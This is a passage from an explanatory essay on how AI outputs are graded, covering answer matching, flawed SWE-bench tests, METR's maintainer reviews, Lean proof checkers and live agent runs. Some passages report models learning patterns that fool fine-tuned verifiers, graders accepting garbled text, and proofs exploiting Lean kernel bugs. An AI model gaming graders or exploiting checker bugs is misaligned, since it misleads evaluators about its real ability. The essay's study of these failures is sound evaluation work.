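The rounding error is still worth a closer look, because the benchmark's designers had planned for small differences. They ran every task three times themselves and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. The usual formula for three runs is

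$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30 \cdot s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the runs and $s$ their standard deviation. That allows about five standard deviations on either side, which is generous. But some programs produce exactly the same number every time. Then $s$ is zero, the interval shrinks to a single point, and any rounded answer falls outside it. The interval allowed for variation between runs and made no separate allowance for rounding. A rule that rounds the key to as many decimals as the output has would have accepted 96.12.

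A flat 1% tolerance would also have accepted it, along with any other value between roughly 95.2 and 97.1. If the test is whether an agent reproduced a specific result, a range that wide might accept a run with the wrong settings.

Kapoor adds that the best agents scored about 20% when the team built the benchmark, and that the grading problems were much less apparent then. This makes sense, since a strict grader can wrongly fail only correct answers. As agents improve, they give more correct answers that the grader might reject, and some agents reach them by methods the designers didn't expect.

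A comparison can also fail because of one wrong symbol, such as > instead of >=. METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found tasks in its own benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score while the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalized models that followed the instructions and rewarded models that ignored them.

### How often rules reject correct answers

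Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured these errors in mathematics. They took 1,000 problems from each of four datasets that developers use for training, had language models answer them, and tested rule-based graders on the answers. GPT-4o supplied the labels for whether an answer agreed with the key. On a sample of 1,000 answers its labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 with human labels. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the chance level.)

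When one of the three popular rule-based graders in the study accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But on average the graders accepted only 86% of the correct answers. They could miss, for instance, that "180 minutes" means the same as "3 hours". A model that solves 70% of the problems would score about 60% with such a grader.

The graders rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems with more complicated answers. This unevenness can change how the models rank. The graders accepted 78% of correct answers on the most difficult of the four datasets and less than 60% on a set of general science questions.

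Zhao and colleagues tested graders on four benchmarks designed for this kind of comparison. Exact match gave the right verdict 57% of the time on average and Math-Verify 66%, while graders built on language models ranged from 84% to about 93%. These figures exaggerate how badly rules do on ordinary outputs, because some of the test cases are deliberately hard. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes one of the four sets, for which the designers selected cases where strong models disagreed and had people label them. On another set, Math-Verify did slightly worse than exact match, so a more tolerant rule isn't always more accurate.

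### Asking a model whether two answers match

Chandak and colleagues publish the full prompt for their reference-guided judge, a method they call answer matching. The prompt instructs the judge to decide only whether the output matches the reference, and states that the judge need not assess correctness. The output must contain at least as much information as the reference, but it can use any wording, so such a judge can easily handle an answer like "one half". Numbers must agree to within 1%. The judge may reason first but must end with a label, "1" for a match or "0" for no match, inside tags that a program can read.

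Matching a response to a reference answer is usually easier than judging its correctness unaided, because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem. An unaided judge must decide whether the response belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question. A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether the response and the reference mean the same thing in the context of the question.

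In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains. Google's Gemma 3 calculated only the gas's entropy change and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. A judge without the answer key has to find the error in the physics, and one prone to the same error will pass the answer, whereas a judge with the key only has to compare 2.89 with zero.

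Chandak and colleagues compared this method with multiple choice and with unaided judges. They measured agreement with the true verdicts by Scott's π, which resembles kappa:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of outputs on which the two sets of verdicts agree, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares that each set marks correct. If 70% of outputs are correct and a grader passes everything, it agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

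The first test used difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and treated Math-Verify's verdicts as correct. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 as a judge without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.97 with the reference answer. Using a multiple-choice version of the problems scored only 0.26, mostly because the model being graded picked correct options for problems it couldn't solve in free form.

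Comparing two letters can hardly go wrong, but the options in a multiple-choice question can give away information about the answer. In the nitrogen question, the correct option is the only one of ten without a unit. When the researchers trained a small model on only the options of MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge, it chose correctly 41% of the time without seeing the questions. The grader is right to mark these choices correct, but the score doesn't measure whether the model can produce the answer.

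For answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 outputs each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to have one correct answer without the multiple-choice options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Judges given a reference answer again agreed with people far better than unaided judges did, and the best agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. More than 80% of the errors made by the strongest unaided judges were wrong answers marked as correct.

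This second comparison somewhat favors the reference-guided judges. The questions were too specialized for the human graders to assess without help, so the graders also compared each output with the key. If the key was wrong and a judge without the key correctly accepted an answer that contradicted it, the study would count that as the judge's mistake.

### When the judge doesn't know the answer

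In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people assess correctness more directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each answer received three human verdicts. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers for which the verdicts gave no clear result. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

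The researchers also knew which questions each judge could answer itself. For GPT-4o, grading one answer at a time, the kappa with the human verdicts was:

| Questions that GPT-4o itself | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The margins in the bottom row are wide, about 0.14 either way, but the gap is much wider. On questions it couldn't answer, GPT-4o judged barely better than chance unless it was given the solution. The other four judges showed the same pattern. A small model with a human-written reference could also outperform GPT-4o without one.

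These judges are old, and current models would answer many more of the 200 questions correctly. The problem is smaller with current models, but it remains because evaluators who want to measure the strongest models look for questions those models get wrong. An unaided judge of similar ability is likely to get those questions wrong too.

### How much detail has to match

A reference-guided judge also needs instructions for partial matches. In Chandak and colleagues' prompt, "Labrador" passes when the key is "dog", but "dog" fails when the key is "Labrador". Similarly, under the guidelines for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024), "December" fails if the key is "December 20", while "December 20, in Paris" passes unless the extra detail is wrong. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), which compares pairs of answers about legal documents, instructs its judge to treat the reference as authoritative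 but not to penalize extra detail, because references can be brief. Its instructions also cover questions that the documents don't answer, where "not found" is the correct response.

Such instructions can change a score considerably. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human ones on legal questions that had official answers. The human raters marked 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, and the judge only 62.1%. The judge and the raters agreed on 88% of answers, but nearly all of the disagreements were false fails (10.8% of all answers, against 0.9% for false passes), which lowered the score by about ten points. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official one.

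If a judge is lenient about extra information, a system could answer "December 20 or December 21" and the judge might accept it because one of the dates is right. Chandak and colleagues say they didn't test whether vague or multiple answers could get past their judges.

### A rule first, then a model

Rules rarely accept a wrong answer, and language models can recognize a right one in an unexpected form, so it makes sense to apply a rule first and send only the rejected answers to a model. When Huang and colleagues did this with small models, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a model trained with the combined grader averaged 57.3% on six math benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rule alone.

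Verifiers fine-tuned for the comparison task did better on the fixed set of answers but were easier to exploit. In the researchers' other training runs, models learned to produce patterns that these verifiers wrongly accepted. When the researchers deliberately tried to fool the graders, even those that wrote out their reasoning could accept empty characters or garbled text. Graders that output a verdict directly were notably harder to fool. A reference answer therefore doesn't protect a model-based grader from a system optimizing against it.

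Zhao and colleagues' system, AutoVerifier, turns recurring errors into new rules. It collects cases where its current verdicts differ from the labels, groups them by type, and drafts a procedure for each group. A procedure becomes code only if it causes no new errors on 5,000 stored examples. Each code module can answer "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and a language model handles any case on which every module abstains. Adding the code raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1% and cut calls to the model by 32%. I would be wary of copying this system without the option to abstain, because the rule that rejected 96.12 had to decide every case.

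Other evaluators choose the comparison method by type of answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact match for one set of factual questions, Math-Verify for mathematics, and a YES/NO judge with the reference answer for several other sets, including general trivia and medical questions. The judge gets only the final answer, so the reasoning that led to it can't sway the verdict. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong model-based grader is highly important when answers are harder to verify, and less so for competition problems with numerical answers.

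### Wrong keys, old keys and missing answers

Krumdick and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's reference answers to the 40 math and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

They also tested how bad references affect judges, using questions that GPT-4o could answer. Across the five judges, kappa with the human verdicts was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with none. It fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain an error. References from unrelated questions did not lower kappa below the no-reference level (it was 0.50), presumably because the judges could tell that they were irrelevant. With GPT-4o answers that people had checked, kappa was 0.61, so an evaluator can let a model draft the references as long as somebody verifies them.

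Occasionally a judge detected an error in the reference and graded the output correctly anyway. The evaluator then can't be sure which standard the judge applied to the other outputs.

Checking a whole answer key takes a lot of work, and some benchmarks don't do it. In the code-quality benchmark from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people supplied the ground truth for 15 of 54 directories, and a model calibrated against human judgment supplied it for the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of the benchmark therefore measures agreement with that model.

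Errors in an answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose 5% of the key's entries are wrong and a model answers 98% of the questions correctly. If the model's errors are unrelated to the key's, it fails about 6.9% of the questions, including 4.9% where its answer is right and the key is wrong. Errors in the key would then cause about seven in ten of its failures. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, they would cause about one in twenty.

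An easy way to find suspect entries is to look for questions on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. A person still has to decide which answer is right. On the nitrogen question, several models might make the same mistake as Gemma and agree on 2.89, even though the key is correct.

Answer keys also go out of date. If the airline raises its refund cap from $100 to $150, a grader with the old key will fail every agent that applies the new cap and pass those that apply the old one. Anthropic mentions this problem for research agents, whose sources change constantly. Some benchmark designers avoid it by asking for questions whose answers won't change. Where that isn't possible, a date and source stored with each entry at least show which ones to recheck.

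The hardest case to grade is a correct answer that isn't in the key. Chandak and colleagues avoided it by keeping only questions with a single correct answer, which removed more than half of their questions and left far fewer on law, psychology and history. An evaluator can list every correct answer when a question has only a handful, but not for a task like summarization, where using a reference may make the grading worse.

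Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested both situations. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors a judge catches and the share of correct material it leaves unflagged. Guessing at random would score 0.5. On questions with one correct answer, giving the judge a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. On news summaries, a judge given the original article scored 0.769, but adding a good human-written summary lowered the score to 0.618. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences with the article alone and 70% with both, probably because it treated anything missing from the reference summary as unsupported, even when the article supported it. The news-summary result comes from one judge and one dataset, though repeated runs gave nearly the same figures.

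Evaluators of long answers can at least check how their judge uses the reference. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives three judges from different developers the case, a reference solution and the essay, and takes the median score. For each case, it also has the judges grade three controls: the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge isn't grading as intended if it gives the reference solution a low score or the solution to a different case a high one.

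Some tasks with many correct answers can, like sudoku, be graded without a stored answer. For example, if the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can grade any drawing by checking it for a loop.

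## Tests and proof checkers that run the output

Comparing a program with a stored answer is a poor way to grade it, because many different programs can solve the same problem. An evaluator can instead run the program against an executable specification, such as a set of tests.

Suppose the airline asks for a function `refund(fare)` that returns the fare, up to a maximum of $100. Two tests might be:

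```
refund(80) == 80
refund(250) == 100
```

A solution that returns `min(fare, 100)` passes both, and so does one built from an if-statement that looks nothing like it.

The same two lines show how such a specification goes wrong. They check only two fares, so a function that pays $80 on every fare below $100 gets a false pass, even though it would refund $80 on a $20 ticket. If the task description had never given the function's name, a programmer who called it `capped_refund` would fail both tests with working code, which is a false fail.

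### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it.

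OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that come with each problem:

- tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue correctly
- regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards

A fix has to pass every test in both sets. Suppose the airline's old code always refunds the full fare. Then `refund(250) == 100` fails before the fix and `refund(80) == 80` passes. A careless fix that always returns 100 would pass the first test but fail the second. Requiring the first set to fail before the fix also checks the tests themselves, since a test that passes on the broken code can't show that the code was repaired.

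The original benchmark had many faults. Some tests were too specific, some descriptions were vague, and some tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then reported scores on this set with most major model releases.

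### Tests that reject working code

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

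They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82 of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They enforced details of the implementation that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for functionality that the description never asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show that `a` is a string.

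The developers who fixed this put part of their solution in a new helper function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports. A model could easily solve the problem with a helper called something else, or with no helper at all. When the grader then loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error before running any tests. The model's fix therefore fails, even if pyreverse now draws what the user asked for.

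The example of tests that are too wide comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds values of $x$ that satisfy $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. When $p$ divides $a$, zero is a solution, but according to the issue, the function leaves it out. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues, which they had never seen.

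The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI picked the 138 for their difficulty, and a test that rejects correct code makes a problem look difficult. If none of the other 362 problems had a flaw, the rate for the whole set would be 16.4%. The tests for those 362 can't be rejecting every correct solution, since o3 solved the problems consistently. Some of the tests might accept incorrect solutions, but a sample chosen from a model's failures is poorly suited to detecting that flaw.

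Even a 16.4% share of flawed problems is large when comparing the best models. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, and the leading score was already within three points of that.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added it around version 4.1. This is *contamination*, where a model has seen a benchmark's problems or solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and for some tasks all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description word for word.

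A test is right to pass working code whether the model worked out the fix or remembered it, so contamination isn't really a grader error. But the score is supposed to predict how the model will do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and remembered fixes make it less reliable for that. Tests that are too narrow make this worse, because a model that remembers the hidden name passes while a model with an equally good original solution fails.

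### SWE-bench Pro, and tests that accept too much

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark built in much the same way but with longer, more realistic tasks from public and private codebases. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

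The estimate comes from two reviews. In the first, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated these tasks inside the codebases, where they could run tests and read the surrounding code. A researcher made the final decision on each, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming their own view before seeing the pipeline's analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

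Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same review, so neither percentage includes flaws that the filter missed, which would make the true rate higher than the estimate. The engineers also knew they were reviewing suspect tasks. That may have made them stricter, which would make the true rate lower.

The audit also found faults that the earlier sample was unlikely to reveal. Some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

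False passes seem to matter here. A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have come from broken tasks. With the pipeline's lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Some of those passes may be correct solutions, for instance where a model correctly guessed an unstated requirement. But repairing the tests would lower the score on some tasks and raise it on others, so 80.3% can't be treated as a minimum.

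OpenAI's explanation for what both audits found is that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate the change they have just made. They already know what the helper function is called. They had no reason to write tests that any correct solution would pass, which a benchmark needs.

Before using a test suite, an evaluator can check for such faults by running it on solutions already known to work or to be broken. The working ones should include several by people who haven't seen the tests, and the broken ones should include lazy solutions such as the function that always returns 100. If a working solution fails or a broken one passes, the suite needs repair. Testing only the developers' own fix isn't enough, because the suite was built so that it passes.

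### What maintainers think of code that passes

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether a project's maintainers would accept the code that SWE-bench Verified marks as correct. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and had them review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

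Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides every merge rate by this baseline, so if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

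METR's standard error of 2.7 points on the gap leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from only 47 patches. A rough 95% interval for that baseline runs from 55% to 81%. Recalculating from METR's averages, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end. The gap is substantial either way, but the 24-point estimate is less precise than its standard error suggests.

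METR lists several conclusions that the result doesn't support. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting would probably fix many of the problems, so the result doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It also isn't a fair comparison with human developers, who normally revise their work after a review. Nor does METR conclude that benchmarks are uninformative or useless for comparing models. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. Its newest model dates from 2025, and newer models might do better.

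Merge rates may have been improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers the evidence weak because the difference is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that led the field when they were released.

An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, describes in more detail what was wrong with code that passed. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, and none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. Only one of those four had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch ready to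 merge, on tasks that had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average.

One of those tasks shows that whether a test is too narrow depends on the task description as well as the test. It asks for a function that cuts a piece out of a string by counting the characters a reader sees. This is harder than it sounds because a computer may store one emoji, such as a family of four, as several units. The developers' tests call the function by name and check that it takes exactly three arguments. These are implementation details, like `get_annotation` in the pylint case, but here the description specifies them, so any programmer who follows it will pass those checks.

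### A wrong test, or a sound test of too little

OpenAI's audits and METR's studies mostly describe different problems, though both are easily read as evidence that tests are unreliable. The audits mainly concern tests that give the wrong verdict on what they are meant to check, as when a working pylint fix fails. The studies mainly concern correct verdicts that people misinterpret. If a patch works but has no documentation, a test is right to pass it as a fix for the issue, but someone may wrongly take that pass to mean the patch is ready to merge.

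| Situation | Verdict on "the patch fixes the issue" | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tests import a helper function that the description never names | False fail | Rewrite the test, or state the name in the task |
| The tests cover three issues and the description covers one | False fail | Remove the extra tests, or describe all three issues |
| The tests check only part of the requested feature | False pass | Add tests |
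| The patch works but is hard to read and lacks documentation | Correct | Add separate criteria, with graders suited to them |

Evaluators can look for a counterexample to tell whether the tests are wrong or the criterion is too narrow. The tests are wrong if evaluators can describe a patch that does everything the task asks and still fails, or one that doesn't and still passes. If they can't, but would still be unhappy to receive a patch that passes, the criterion is too narrow. More tests won't help much if the patch lacks something like ease of maintenance.

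METR's maintainers reported both problems. When they rejected a patch that had passed the tests, they recorded the reason as a failure of core functionality, damage to other code, or poor code quality. The first two are mostly false passes, which better tests could have caught, but the tests don't measure quality. Maintainers accepted only a slightly larger share of patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected patches had failed only on quality, which a single pass rate would not show.

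METR and OpenAI appear to disagree about how often tests reject good code. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch worth merging. OpenAI found tests that rejected working code in dozens of problems. But METR's sample is small and not random, and one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five. METR also counted only patches that a maintainer would merge, so a patch that worked but was badly written would count as a wrongful rejection for OpenAI but not for METR.

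### Proof checkers

A proof can cover every possible input, while tests try only a finite number. For the refund function, it isn't hard to prove that $\min(x, 100) \le 100$ for every number $x$, and a computer can check the proof.

The mathematician Thomas Hales, who spent years on formal proofs, defines one in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software generally does the checking because there are so many steps. The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A user writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof as code. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

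This makes a proof checker about the best grader for AI output. It needs no stored proof to compare with, and it can check a proof no matter who wrote it, how strange it looks or whether anyone understands it. A proof about every fare also covers the fares that tests might miss.

Proof checking has only recently become a practical way to grade outputs, because writing formal proofs used to take so much work. Formalizing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

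Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, and even running the check can take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, describes how Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at the Fermat proof. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic had lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

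### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is itself a program, and it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one, you always reach 1.) Lean accepted the proof even though it was invalid. The kernel skipped a check on part of a certain kind of definition, and the proof had an invalid expression in that part (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The developers had a fix an hour after someone reported the bug.

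The usual safeguard is a second checker written by a different programmer. The Collatz proof had also passed one of these, called nanoda. Nanoda inspected the place that the kernel skipped, but the copy Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had ported that part of the code from it.

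Shortly afterwards, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura thinks independent checking still works, because fooling both programs took two separate bugs. The details favor de Moura in this case, since an up-to-date nanoda should have rejected the proof. But Paulson has a point about the track record of independent checkers, and lean4lean shows that a second checker adds little if it copies the first.

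Lean's developers have since added a single command that rechecks a proof with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. That proof relies on the official kernel to check it, and a compiler bug could still cause a wrong verdict, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. People used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

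For most evaluations, the remaining risk from the kernel is small. Breitner, who created con-leche, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to. An evaluator who trains a model on the checker's verdicts has more reason to worry, since the training would reward any exploit the model found. Such an evaluator can run several checkers with little more effort than running one.

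### Whether the statement says what people meant

A much more common difficulty is that the kernel checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement. It has no access to what people wanted the statement to mean. Xena's post gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The real theorem is about positive numbers. The statement still looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

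This mistake would do little harm, because a false statement has no proof and somebody would soon notice that none could be found. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. If the formal version covered only $n = 3$, the proof checker would accept a proof of a small part of the theorem without warning. Similarly, "the refund never exceeds $100" is provable for a function that always pays nothing.

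In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and reports that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI said only that the code went with the paper, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture was checked.

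A Lean expert can usually compare a statement with the paper quickly, but it takes much longer when the statement depends on new definitions. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement is short but relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author has yet to meet anyone who has checked them all carefully, and considers the strongest evidence that they are right to be that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem.

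That is evidence that the definitions left no group out of the list, but not that they let in nothing extra. If a group were missing, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. The proof would still go through with an extra entry, because the theorem would be weaker but still true.

### The Yang–Mills proof

The most careful human check of a formal statement so far concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved that the theory exists mathematically in four dimensions, the first part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that only five physicists were allowed to read the proof at first.

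In a statement of November 3, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe what their five-member committee checked. Rather than look for gaps in the logic, they checked whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code match the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agrees with the informal one.

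On November 25 Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its result was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, and the submission passed them. So the models had proved what OpenAI announced, but the kernel's check of the first theorem wasn't enough to show it. The committee concluded that a computer can determine whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced.

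They also found that OpenAI's material doesn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on. Proper credit is a sound criterion for a scientific result, but like the documentation missing from METR's patches, it isn't covered by the checker.

### The written proof is a separate output

Mathematicians usually want a proof they can read, and AI systems often produce one alongside the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean's approval of the code does not show that the written proof is correct. An AI translating a written proof into Lean only has to produce code that Lean accepts. If a written step is wrong or ambiguous, the AI can still produce a correct Lean proof by proving something slightly different or taking another route.

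Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that solutions can blow up, meaning that they stop being well behaved, when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch would be a reason not to use the Lean proof as a check on the written argument, but the Lean proof would still establish the theorem if the theorem is correctly stated.

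They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem on a standard scale of computational difficulty, including the halting problem. Like Wentworth's argument from the halting problem, this result is about the worst case. It rules out a translator that is always faithful, but to learn how often translations go wrong in practice, an evaluator has to compare some with the original prose.

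An evaluator can avoid much of this by deciding on the formal statement before any model sees the problem. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems works this way. Its organizers review each proposed problem before adding it to the benchmark, and prefer problems that need few new definitions beyond Lean's existing library, perhaps a page or so. A program then checks every submitted proof. The slow human review happens only once per problem, and the model being graded can't influence what its proof has to establish.

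## Live runs of the whole system

A test suite or proof checker needs only the code or proof it is checking. But an agent that handles refunds asks questions, looks up bookings and changes records, so its closing message is a small part of what it produces. Evaluators can grade such an agent with a *live run*, in which they run the whole system, with its tools and instructions, in a real or simulated environment and grade what happens.

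A live run can still be graded wrongly if the evidence it produces is misinterpreted. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One of its checks counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a database log, but the command could appear there without having run. This mistake inflated agents' scores by 32.5%.

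### From a sandbox to real customers

Evaluators can choose how realistic the environment should be. More realistic settings generally give them less control.

| Setting | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with a resettable database | Actions have consequences, and every trial starts from the same state | Somebody has to build the data, tools and policy, and the agent meets only what they built |
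| Simulated user | The agent has to draw out information over a conversation | The simulated user makes mistakes and behaves differently each time |
| Real software, offline | Actual screens, files and error messages | Slower runs, and software versions to keep fixed |
| Open internet | Current information and pages that nobody prepared for the test | Pages change, nobody can reset them, and actions can affect strangers |
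| Production traffic and A/B tests | Real people with real needs | Customers bear the mistakes, and often nobody knows the right outcome |

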